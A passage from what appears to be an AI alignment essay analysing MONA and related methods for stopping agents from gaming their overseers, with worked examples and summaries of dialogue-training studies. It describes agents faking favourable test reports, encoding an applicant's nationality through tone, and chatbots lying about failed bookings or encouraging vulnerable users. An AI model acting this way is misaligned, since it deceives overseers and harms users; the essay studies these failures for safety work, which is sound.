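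So MONA leaves unrewarded some informing that nobody should want. If the overseer decides whether long logs are worthwhile before seeing one, the agent gains nothing by using a log to overcome the overseer's suspicion and earn a better rating later. But a suspicious overseer may still request long logs by mistake, and MONA doesn't prevent this. An overseer who puts $q$ at 0.5 when it is really 0.97 will approve of a test worth 8.88, although an untested B is worth 9.4.

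An alternative is to reward the agent for whatever makes the overseer's beliefs more accurate. That would reward long logs too, unless someone deducted for the effort of reading them. It would also penalize the well-meant interference that Emmons and colleagues describe.

### The diamond and the two boxes

If the overseer in the first row of the table had known what the agent knew, they would have put $q$ at 0.9 and approved of the test. Christiano gives an example to explain why the overseer might not need to know more than the agent. An AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. People could find out which with enough time, but for an approval-directed AI to choose well, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the AI knows and how long it has to think. Christiano argues that if the overseer has at least as much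 evidence as the AI and thinks for at least as long, the AI does as well by predicting the overseer's opinion as by predicting where the diamond is.

A standard rule of probability shows why. Let $K$ be everything the AI knows, let $K^+$ be everything the overseer knows, and suppose that $K^+$ includes $K$. Write $U(y)$ for the true value of an action $y$. If the overseer rates each action at its expected value, and both start from the same assumptions, then

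$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid K^+]\,\big|\,K\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid K].$$

The left side is the rating the AI expects, and the right side is its own estimate of the action's value. They are equal for every action, so the action with the highest expected rating is also the one the AI estimates to be best.

An overseer who lacks information the AI has can train it to choose badly, but an overseer's extra information does no harm. Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes, and the AI has noticed a scratch that makes it 90% likely that the diamond is in the right-hand box. An overseer who hasn't seen the scratch, and has a hunch about the left-hand box, trains the AI to choose that box and be wrong nine times out of ten. An overseer who has seen the scratch trains it to choose the right-hand box. So does an overseer who has secretly opened both boxes, because the AI doesn't know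 what that overseer found and expects the overseer to approve of the right-hand box with 90% probability.

Suppose the AI can now shake the boxes before choosing. To judge whether it should, the overseer needs to know only what the AI knows about whether rattling is a good clue, not how the boxes will rattle. An overseer who meets Christiano's condition will therefore approve of every test that the AI has good reason to run.

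However, the condition covers only what the AI knows, so an overseer who shares all of that knowledge will still give no credit for some helpful tests. If neither the AI nor the overseer suspects that diamonds rattle, the overseer won't reward shaking the boxes. Ordinary RL would reinforce shaking through trial and error, because episodes with shaking go better.

The condition also makes notes and disclosures less important than they are in practice, because an overseer who already has all the agent's knowledge doesn't need the agent to pass any of it on. Real overseers lack some of that knowledge, which makes documentation valuable but may also keep them from seeing its value.

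### Informed oversight

*Informed oversight* is the problem of giving the overseer everything the agent knows about how good an action is. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the problem for a strong agent that supervises a weaker one. The weaker agent produces an action $y$, and the stronger agent gives it a reward $R(y)$ meant to make it do its best to maximize $U$. This works if $R(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to the weaker agent, which means roughly that the weaker agent can't predict the estimate's errors. According to the page, this is hard to achieve even when the overseer is smarter, and the difficulty is a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents.

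An agent can know more about its own action than a smarter overseer does. Suppose an agent copied some records twice while merging two databases. It knows which ones because it made the copies. A much more intelligent overseer would still have to search a million rows to find them, and might not think to search. The agent can then predict that the overseer will overrate the merged database.

Christiano suggested rewarding the agent for informative explanations as well as for good actions. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the agent may still withhold a good explanation if it would lower the overseer's rating of the action. For example, if an explanation lowers the rating by 3 and earns 1 for informativeness, the agent gets more total reward by withholding it.

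Even partial success at informed oversight would help a lot. The overseer who put $q$ at 0.2 needed only enough of the agent's knowledge to raise that estimate to 0.26.

### Learning that the agent can't steer

Another approach tries to block tampering while still crediting the agent for honest evidence, without requiring the overseer to know more. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn what to value while acting on it. Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine 1. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career.

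A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. In an *unriggable* process, that average is the same for every policy. An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter requirement: facts about the world determine the right reward function, and the agent's actions can only reveal it. If the two parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals what both think.

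Applying the same definitions to the overseer's belief that plan B is sound can separate the honest test from the doctored report. Suppose the overseer's estimate of $q$ is correct. An honest test raises the belief to 1 with probability $q$ and lowers it to 0 otherwise, so the average belief stays at $q$. A doctored report always raises it to 1. A rule against changing the average belief would permit the test and forbid the doctored report.

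Leaving the average unchanged isn't enough, though. If $q$ is 0.5, a report that reverses the true result also leaves the average at 0.5. The overseer then rejects B when it is sound and approves it when it isn't, which is worth −3 on average, while the honest test is worth 7. Armstrong and colleagues give a similar example in chess. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and normally the agent earns its reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward without changing sides. The average reward function doesn't change, but the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier. Requiring the process to be uninfluenceable rules this out.

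In a small gridworld version of the career example, a riggable process distorted how the agent gathered information. When the agent knew that its mother would say banker and its father would say doctor, it walked over to ask its mother before collecting the money, which reduced its reward from 9.9 to 9.5. When it knew that both would say doctor, it avoided asking, because the answer would have committed it to the smaller reward, and went for the money. That earned −0.1 by the standard its parents would have set, whereas following their advice would have earned 0.9.

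Armstrong and colleagues can make any such process uninfluenceable by using a hypothetical answer. An agent told to maximize the reward that people will write down and put in an envelope in an hour can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to what people would have written had they never switched the agent on, writing a note achieves nothing, but the agent still benefits from finding out what people want. In the gridworld, the corrected agent went straight to the right square whenever it already knew the answer.

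To use this method, designers need a default policy that defines the hypothetical and a list of possible environments with their probabilities. They also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This warning applies to most overseers, because they change their minds during a project.

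Honest tests also look rigged to an overseer who wrongly puts $q$ at 0.2 and trusts that estimate, because the tests come back "sound" nine times out of ten and raise the average belief from 0.2 to 0.9. Using the average belief to detect rigging requires the correct $q$, and an overseer who had it would have approved of the test anyway. The overseer could instead check how the agent produced each report, but they believed the doctored report because they couldn't see that.

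### Cutting only some paths

A more selective method than MONA would keep the long horizon and remove credit only for effects that pass through tampering. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop a version of this. Designers mark part of the environment as *delicate*, which means that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent then chooses its action $a$ to maximize the expected return, calculated as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action $\bar{a}$. Write $Z_{\bar{a}}$ for that development:

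$$a = \arg\max_{a'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{return after } a' \text{, with the delicate part set to } Z_{\bar{a}}\right].$$

In one toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, so it takes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. Similarly, a MONA agent makes good use of unapproved information if it arrives, but has no reason to arrange to get it.

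In the example of the two plans, the method's effect depends heavily on what the designers mark as delicate. If they mark the overseer's belief, the honest test and the doctored report both lose their credit, since both work by changing that belief. With the belief fixed at 0.2, the overseer stays with plan A and each action is worth $6 - 1 = 5$. This is stricter than MONA, which credits a test whose value the overseer foresees.

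To cut only the tampering, the designers need a finer diagram that separates the test's finding from the report's contents. They could then score each action as if the report matched the finding, or were blank if there was no test. The honest test would earn its full $5 + 4q$ and the doctored report would earn 5, as intended. But the designers would need the true finding to calculate those scores, and anyone who had it could show it to the overseer instead.

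Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their method requires designers to draw the causal diagram, choose the default action and observe the delicate part at least partially, which is hard if that part is somebody's beliefs. Deciding what counts as delicate is a moral choice. For effects that go beyond one time step, designers generally can't get the necessary quantities from experiments, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. MONA's designers only have to decide where a step ends and stop the overseer from looking past it, which explains much of MONA's appeal even though it treats good and bad influence alike.

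The method also requires a condition it can't guarantee, called stability, which means that the delicate part of the environment is safe from harm that nobody is trying to cause. In a test on a simulated article recommender, treating users' preferences as delicate made them drift less than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. An overseer's knowledge may be unstable in a similar way. In a long and complicated project, an overseer can fall steadily further behind even if nobody tries to mislead them.

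### Modelling what the overseer believes

Lang and colleagues suggest correcting for the evaluator's limited view instead of restricting the agent. If the designers know what the evaluator will believe after seeing each log, they can infer from the ratings what the evaluator values. Hiding an error would then no longer benefit the agent, because the training process would account for the evaluator not having seen it.

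They tested this correction with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. In three of four settings, it led to the best policy where standard training had failed, although they attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the agent still learned to hide errors. A successful installation there produced the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so no amount of feedback could have shown how the evaluator valued each case separately.

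With real people, the designers would have to estimate beliefs that differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in this estimate cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that knowing the beliefs exactly would leave no ambiguity about the values. They also doubt that people form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, and suggest modelling only the features that matter to the reward.

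One alternative they mention is to combine cheap evaluations based on a partial view with a few expensive ones in which the evaluator sees everything. For the two plans, the arithmetic is encouraging. Suppose ordinary RL trains the agent, and on a random fraction $p$ of episodes someone checks how plan B really turned out. A doctored report then averages $9(1-p) + p(20q - 11)$, and the honest test still earns $5 + 4q$. The honest test comes out ahead when

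$$20p(1-q) > 4(1-q),$$

so checking slightly more than one episode in five is enough, whatever $q$ is. The honest test keeps all its credit, including from an overseer who never saw the point of it. The calculation assumes that the agent can't tamper with the checks or predict when they will happen, and that the true result of plan B becomes known soon enough to use in training.

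## Evidence from dialogue training

The losses in the last two sections came from invented numbers. The closest real measurements come from chatbot training, which usually works much like MONA. People, or a model that imitates their preferences, rate one reply at a time, and training makes highly rated replies more likely, with no credit for how the conversation goes afterwards. MONA's designers have described the two methods as similar.

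Chatbots trained on ratings of single replies seldom ask users what they mean. A clarifying question gives the user nothing at first and helps only through what the chatbot learns from the answer. Researchers have tried giving such questions credit for later turns, and the results give a rough idea of what single-reply ratings miss.

The evidence is indirect because none of these studies tests MONA. A MONA overseer tries to predict how useful an action will be, while the raters of single replies in these studies mostly judge the reply as it stands. The studies also don't use ordinary RL for comparison. Instead, they simulate what happens after a reply and include the result in its rating, so they compare two kinds of rating rather than two optimization horizons.

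### Asking what the user means

A question about football may refer to either of two sports, so a chatbot that guesses which one will mislead some users. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that chatbots guess because raters compare replies without seeing how the conversation continues. A complete answer that assumes one meaning can look better to these raters than a clarifying question, which hasn't answered anything yet.

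Their alternative is to rate a clarifying question by the answers it leads to. Each query in their data has one or more correct answers from human annotators, and they treat each answer as a separate user who wants it. A simulated user replies to the clarifying question as someone looking for that answer would, and a model then gives its final answer. If user $i$ of $k$ wants $y_i$ and gets $\hat{y}_i$, the clarifying question scores

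$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i\right],$$

which is the share of users who got what they wanted. A direct answer gets the same kind of score without the extra turn, and it wins ties. If three users want three different answers, a direct answer scores at most 1/3, while a good clarifying question can score 1. Zhang and colleagues call these "double-turn" preferences.

For the single-turn baseline, they ranked the same candidate questions with Starling, a ready-made reward model trained on over 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. They tested every system on 1,960 queries. The table shows F1, a score out of 100 for how well each system's answers match the ones users wanted.

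| Base model | Always answers directly | Always asks, no preference training | Always asks, single-turn ratings | Always asks, double-turn ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Models trained on double-turn ratings scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than models trained on single-turn ratings. Llama 3 and Gemma scored almost the same with single-turn ratings as with no preference training.

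Both kinds of training started from a model that always asks, so those 4.4 to 5.6 points measure the loss from asking worse questions, not from failing to ask. If single-turn ratings stopped a chatbot from asking altogether, the loss could be closer to the roughly 12-point gap between the first and last columns. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, because the system they trained to choose between asking and answering used double-turn ratings. The Llama 2 version of that system answered 44% of queries directly and scored 24.3, while answering the same share at random scored 23.4, so it had learned fairly little about when to ask.

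The two kinds of rating differ in what they measure as well as in how far they look ahead. Starling scores general quality without using the correct answers, whereas the double-turn score uses the annotators' answers. Looking ahead didn't reliably help without a good way of scoring what came next. Another variant simulated the user's reply but scored the question by how probable the correct answers then became. It reached only 27.2 with Llama 2, slightly worse than Starling, although it reached 31.5 with Gemma.

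Compared with single-turn ratings, double-turn ratings added about 7 points on unambiguous queries for all three models, but only 2.5 to 5 points on ambiguous ones. This is odd, because if clarifying questions helped by resolving ambiguity, the gains should be larger on ambiguous queries. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such questions can help a model find the right answer even when the query is clear. However, the simulated user knows the answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still strongly hint at it. Real people usually ask a factual question because they don't know the answer, so some of this gain may disappear with real users.

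### Longer conversations

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the same idea to tasks that take several turns. They rate a reply $m_j$ by the average quality of the conversations that might follow it:

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\left[R^{*}(\text{conversation so far},\, m_j,\, \text{future})\right].$$

Here $R^{*}$ is a score for success at the task plus a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is, minus a penalty for length. The average is estimated from three simulated continuations of up to two further turns each. A language model plays the user and is given the goal, such as a finished article the user would be happy with.

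In one example, three ways of rating replies gave different results. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides the code at once, assuming the user wants everything in lower case with common words removed. The other first asks the user about these choices. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Scoring by task success gave both replies zero, because the first reply's code was wrong and the second contained no code. Ratings based on simulated conversations strongly favoured the question, because the user's answers led to code that passed every test.

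For the document-editing task, Wu and colleagues also trained models on each kind of reward. Models trained with simulated future turns produced articles closer to the target, in shorter and more interactive conversations, than models trained on immediate rewards. One of the immediate rewards used the same $R^{*}$ and differed only in leaving out future turns, so this comparison is cleaner than the one with Starling. However, it covers a single task with simulated users.

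The study's headline 18.5% improvement in task performance comes from a different comparison. It is the average relative gain over the original model when prompted to ask clarifying questions.

| Task and measure | Original model | Told to ask questions | Trained on simulated futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing, overlap with the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding, % of tests passed | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
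| Mathematics, % correct | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The prompt alone accounts for about 60% of the total improvement in document editing, 45% in coding and 27% in mathematics. Training added a further 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points, respectively. This is encouraging for MONA, because whoever wrote the prompt knew that questions tend to help later and didn't need to simulate any conversations. An overseer with the same general knowledge could approve of questions in advance.

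General knowledge is an imprecise guide to when a model should ask questions, though. The prompted model often asked unnecessary ones, and an overseer who approved of every question would probably teach the same habit. Training on simulated futures didn't entirely prevent it either. Wu and colleagues trained a model on coding, then gave it clear and ambiguous questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but it also failed to answer 28% of the clear ones directly, up from about 10%.

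Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. They report 17.6% higher satisfaction with the assistant trained on simulated futures. People also finished 10.4% faster with it than with the original model, and 15.6% faster than with the prompted one. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". None of the participants used a model that the researchers had trained on immediate rewards, so the study leaves open how much of the improvement came from looking ahead.

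### Ratings with hindsight

Both of these studies simulate the rest of a conversation, whereas *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates what happens to the user after the conversation ends. In its main task, a chatbot advises a shopper who wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper can't. The shopper then buys one of the products or nothing.

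Liang and colleagues compare ratings that the shopper gives straight after the conversation with ratings given after finding out how the purchase turned out. Let $z$ be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the facts about the products, and $U(s,z)$ the value of what the shopper goes on to do. The two ratings then correspond to

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\left[U(s,z)\right],$$

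where $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is what the shopper believes about the products and $P_W$ is a simulator's estimate of the facts. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, it changes the shopper's beliefs and so raises the first value. It can't change the facts in the second, because the simulator doesn't take them from the conversation.

A large language model played the shopper, supplied the ratings and simulated the outcomes. Training chatbots on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true utility below zero. True utility is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid for buying a suitable one. In one example, none of the products had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings told the truth.

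The researchers then recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained in each way. Immediately after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the other. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's stayed about the same at 3.71. True utility averaged −0.16 with the first chatbot and 0.43 with the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with the first and 23% with the second.

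Admitting that no product has 8K resolution is a good example of an unrewarded helpful action, because it disappoints the shopper now but prevents a bad purchase later. Since the shopper also gives the ratings, the admission is the closest thing in these studies to a disclosure that informs the overseer. Training on immediate ratings failed to reward this admission and also rewarded the lie that a product had 8K resolution.

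But a shopper who has to take the chatbot's word for everything makes a poor overseer. Someone who could see the product table would notice the false claim before the shopper bought anything, and could rate the reply accordingly without hindsight. Most of the 0.59 difference in utility therefore comes from the overseer knowing much less than the agent, which can be remedied either by hindsight or by showing the overseer the table.

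Farquhar and colleagues discuss this study and object to hindsight as the remedy. They treat the chatbot's behaviour as sycophancy, a single-step hack, and warn that ratings based on outcomes can lead to multi-step hacks, as they did in the loan task. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it would be safer to keep ratings based on foresight and handle single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight.

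The two experiments are consistent with each other. Liang and colleagues prevent the chatbot from influencing the simulated facts, but it can still influence the shopper's decision, which depends on $z$. That influence is harmless when the measure of success is right, because the chatbot's job is to steer shoppers towards a suitable television. In the loan task, the measure wrongly rewarded decisions that used nationality, and steering the decision was the hack. Hindsight improves a rating when people can trust the way they score outcomes, as in the shopping task, where the researchers could calculate the true utility exactly.

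Even there, hindsight may be incomplete. In the study with real people, participants who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot trained on ratings like theirs had no suitable product to offer, it could protect its rating by discouraging people from buying without telling them why.

### Manipulation within one reply

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that learned something similar. The researchers trained it over several rounds on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

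In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, a hotel or a table, and the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. The researchers then had another language model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but began to suggest that users might not want to make the trip after all.

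This matters for MONA because a short horizon should prevent such manipulation only if it needs more than one turn, and in two of the four settings it doesn't. In the therapy setting, users describe a temptation such as gambling or drugs, and some of them give high ratings to a chatbot that encourages them to give in. In the politics setting, users reward strong agreement with their views. In both settings, each conversation is one message and one reply, so there are no later ratings for MONA to exclude. If these users supplied the approval, MONA would train the same behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't solve sycophancy.

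In the therapy setting, even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage them in a single reply, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The lie about the booking also works in a single reply, because it pleases the user immediately.

Later ratings do matter in the remaining setting, where the user asks for advice on whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Users who go ahead enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks in its first message, which made users much more likely to go ahead. MONA would stop that message from getting credit for the higher ratings that follow. But the researchers built the link between going ahead and higher ratings into the simulation, and they concede that it's unrealistic.

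A second turn can also make manipulation easier by showing the chatbot which users to manipulate. In one variant of the therapy setting, the user's opening message gave little sign of whether they were vulnerable. The chatbot struggled to distinguish vulnerable users from others in one-turn conversations but had no difficulty with two turns. In another variant, where both groups sent identical opening messages, the chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

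This is the harmful counterpart to the clarifying-question experiments. Giving a chatbot credit for later turns gives it an incentive to ask what the user wants. If some users reward harmful replies, it also has an incentive to ask questions that identify them. If each reply were rated on its own, either kind of question would earn credit only if the overseer approved of it, and an overseer can easily approve of one kind and not the other.

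The study offers little evidence on longer horizons. Williams and colleagues optimized over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. But training was unstable at that length, so they attribute the result to a weak training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve.

All of the users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. Users are also easier to game than most overseers would be. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person's weaknesses. An outside rater would also immediately reject most of the therapy replies. In the therapy and politics settings, filtering by an outside model removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned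 harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

### Between a first impression and a simulated future

Measuring what MONA loses on clarifying questions would require training the same chatbot in at least three ways: on ratings of each reply as it stands, on ratings given after a simulated conversation, and on the judgments of an overseer who knows the task and has to predict how the conversation will go. None of these studies includes the third version, the only one that resembles MONA. The shopper in *RLHS* makes predictions but lacks the facts to make them well.

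The result would probably fall between the other two, so the gains from simulated futures are more like an upper limit on MONA's loss in these tasks than an estimate of it. For the quality of clarifying questions, that limit is about 5 F1 points. The real loss could be much smaller, because most people understand why a chatbot would ask which sport someone means. After all, a simple prompt achieved a quarter to three fifths of the improvement in Wu and colleagues' tasks.

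The ceiling applies only to actions that pay off within a turn or two for reasons almost anyone can see. It doesn't cover actions like Byrnes's question to the bolt supplier or a note on a failed approach, which may help only much later. A simulation that stops after two turns would not count those benefits either, so MONA could lose far more on such actions than these experiments would show.

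## Letting approval depend more on outcomes

In the dialogue experiments, clarifying questions earned more credit when ratings took into account some of what happened next. A MONA designer can also let approval depend on later results, but this can reward hacks again. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. These differ in *outcome dependence*, which is how much the approval reflects what happened after the action. Farquhar and colleagues expect more outcome dependence to increase observed reward and reduce safety, but they leave testing this in a realistic setting to others.

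Two of the earlier invented examples show what each construction recovers. In the first, an agent can patch a crashing program, which is worth 5 in total, or redesign it. The overseer could get only 4 out of the redesign, but the agent could get 10. In the second, an agent can carry out plan A, which is worth 6, spend 1 unit testing the riskier plan B first, or spend 1 unit faking a favourable test report. Plan B has a 90% chance of being sound, but the overseer puts the chance at 20%. The overseer can't tell a fake report from a real one, and nobody checks how plan B turned out.

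| Where the approval comes from | Redesign (patch scores 5) | Honest test (plan A scores 6) | Faked test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer predicts finishing the task alone | 4 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Overseer predicts the agent finishing it | 10 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Better-informed forecasters predict the score | 10 | 8.6 | 9 |
| Overseer actually finishes the task | 4 | 8.6 | 9 |
| Agent finishes it in a simulator | 10 | 8.6 | 9 |
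| Agent finishes it for real | 10 | 8.6 | 9 |

The table favors the constructions because it assumes that every forecaster is right about everything except the overseer's 20% figure. Even so, whenever the honest test regains its credit, the fake gets more.

### Forecasts by the overseer

In the safest construction, the overseer imagines taking over after the agent's action and approves if the action would help them finish the task. This credits every plan the overseer could carry out, such as making a backup before a risky change. The redesign gets no credit for its advantage, because the overseer would carry it out badly. Farquhar and colleagues think this construction is probably too conservative.

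The overseer can instead predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent then does. This restores credit for plans that people can recognize as good but couldn't carry out themselves, such as the redesign or any plan that needs a million routine checks. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they say their main experiments use this kind of approval.

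Predicting the agent's success requires some care. An overseer who notices that the agent usually gets good scores may start to approve its odd-looking first steps for that reason. If the good scores came from hacks, the overseer is rewarding the agent for preparing to hack.

In an interview with David Lindner, Daniel Filan described another way for outcomes to get into an overseer's forecast. In his example, an AI that makes chemicals happens on one that is slightly neurotoxic and leaves people woozy and content. The overseer expects to feel good and approve later, so they approve now. Training then favours slightly more toxic chemicals. Lindner had no answer to the example as Filan told it, and said the outcome reward was "leaking into the approval feedback". The overseer can avoid this by asking whether the result would be good by their present standards, rather than whether they will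 like it when it comes.

Neither kind of forecast helps with the honest test. The overseer undervalues it because of a wrong belief about plan B, and imagining the future more carefully doesn't correct that belief.

### Better-informed forecasters

An overseer who lacks the knowledge to judge an action can ask someone who has it. Farquhar and colleagues mention opening a prediction market, where traders bet on the result, or commissioning a research team. An aircraft engineer could see why a bolt supplier's tempering temperature would be useful to an agent. Traders who know that plan B is probably sound would give the test its full 8.6.

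Accurate forecasts of reward can then mislead the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the loan task, traders might notice that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality. They would correctly predict a high reward and have no reason to mention that the designers wouldn't want the hint. The overseer would see the high price, approve of the summary, and unknowingly train the agent to hack. In the table, the fake scores 9 because the traders correctly predict that the overseer will be fooled by it.

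Lindner noted that a market of traders who all think like the overseer might still be safe, since none of them would foresee the hack. It may fail once some of them do, so more skilful traders can make the approval worse. In a related objection to prediction markets, one reader of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues suggested that perhaps no single person understands the strategy, and the traders are only guessing that it will somehow lead to whatever counts as success.

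A research team seems safer than a market, because the overseer can ask the team for its reasons, while a market provides only a price. It would also help to pay traders according to a thorough later investigation, so that they gain nothing from predicting that a faked outcome will fool the overseer. But somebody has to carry out the investigation often enough for the traders to take it seriously.

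### When the overseer finishes the task

The overseer can also complete the task themselves after the agent's action, in a realistic simulator or for real, instead of predicting the outcome. The reward they achieve becomes the approval for that action.

This construction suits informing actions particularly well, because it measures how much better the overseer does with what the agent has left them. An overseer who expected nothing from the test still reads the result and chooses better because of it. A note on a failed approach gets credit if it stops the overseer from repeating the mistake. The redesign gets no more credit than before, because the overseer still has to finish it.

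Some hacks remain unrewarded. In the camera gridworld, an overseer who takes over is unlikely to push a second box into the hole, so the agent gains nothing by blocking the camera. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that the overseer may complete a hack without realizing it, which gives the agent an incentive to nudge them into it. For example, a slanted document can change what the overseer does as effectively as a clear one.

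They tested this in the loan task. The agent wrote its summary as usual, and then a frozen model, which training did not change, read it and decided whether to accept the application. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Because training still treated each step separately, the agent had no reason to coordinate with its own later decision, though it still had a reason to coordinate with the frozen model.

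The hack returned. The agent learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions depended on that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's loan decisions changed too, which had not happened when approval came from a language model that rated the summary itself.

The experiment can also be read as an attempt to restore the reward for helpful summaries, and a separate check gives a rough idea of how much reward there was to gain. Farquhar and colleagues gave the MONA agent's neutral summaries to a frozen model, which earned about half as much reward from them as the agent did. The agent averaged roughly 0.4, so the frozen model averaged around 0.2. Clearer summaries could have raised its score to 0.4, the highest average possible without using nationality, while slanted ones could have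 raised it to 1. About three quarters of the available improvement therefore came from the hack. That proportion reflects data designed to make using nationality tempting. With a correct reward, all of the improvement would have been legitimate.

The gridworld experiments illustrate the safer case. They used an expert's expected reward as approval, which is what this construction would give on average if the expert played out every position many times. No hack resulted because the researchers already had the right reward and an expert who wouldn't cheat.

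### Step scores in current practice

People already use approval of this kind to train language models on reasoning problems, usually to improve performance and without MONA's single-step training. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes one such method, called progress rewards, which Setlur and colleagues developed. A second policy $\mu$, the "prover", tries to finish the solution from the point the model has reached. The score for step $i$ is the change that the step makes to the prover's expected success:

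$$A_i = V^{\mu}(\text{solution up to step } i) - V^{\mu}(\text{solution up to step } i-1).$$

The prover makes four attempts with a reference model and keeps the best. Suppose the reference model would succeed 10% of the time before a step and 20% afterwards. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds rises from 34% to 59%, so the step scores about 0.25. A step can earn this credit even if nobody understands why it helps, which MONA's basic form does not allow.

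Adding up the scores for a whole solution shows what comes back with it. Each $V^{\mu}$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the last and the first:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i = R - V^{\mu}(\text{empty solution}),$$

where $R$ is the final reward. The second term doesn't depend on anything the model does. If training credits each step with all the scores that follow it, the best policy is therefore whichever one gets the highest final reward, including by hacking. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves the general result, that step scores of this type lead to the same optimal policy as the original reward, whichever policy does the finishing.

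Training each step only on its own score would limit the damage somewhat, because the model could then exploit only what the prover would go on to do. The agent in the loan experiment was limited in the same way and still found something to exploit.

### When the agent finishes the task

The redesign needs the agent's own skill, so a designer might let the agent finish the task in a simulator and base approval on the result. This restores the reward for every helpful plan that works in the simulator, even if no person could have foreseen its value, but it also restores the reward for every hack that works there.

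Farquhar and colleagues see one remaining benefit. Training can't reward the agent for exploiting features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. This rules out some hacks, but it rules out helpful actions for the same reason. If the simulator has no bolt supplier, the question about tempering temperatures achieves nothing. They add that a designer who has gone this far could just as well use ordinary RL in the simulator.

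Lindner thought a simulation could still make an overseer more careful. In the chemical example, an overseer who sees themselves take the drug and then approve of it in a simulated future would presumably be suspicious, whereas an overseer who rates the real result has already taken the drug. Filan replied that the same suspicion would hurt an honest agent whose strange business plan does very well in the simulation. The overseer can either trust the simulated result or insist on understanding it, but insisting brings back the original loss.

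In the last construction, the overseer lets the whole episode play out for real, looks at the final reward, and does the calculation that ordinary RL would have done. MONA then has the same incentives as ordinary RL and no safety benefit. Filan told Lindner that if approval is the *Q-function* of the real reward (the total reward expected after taking a given action), MONA is "literally doing the same thing as normal RL".

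### Longer optimization horizons

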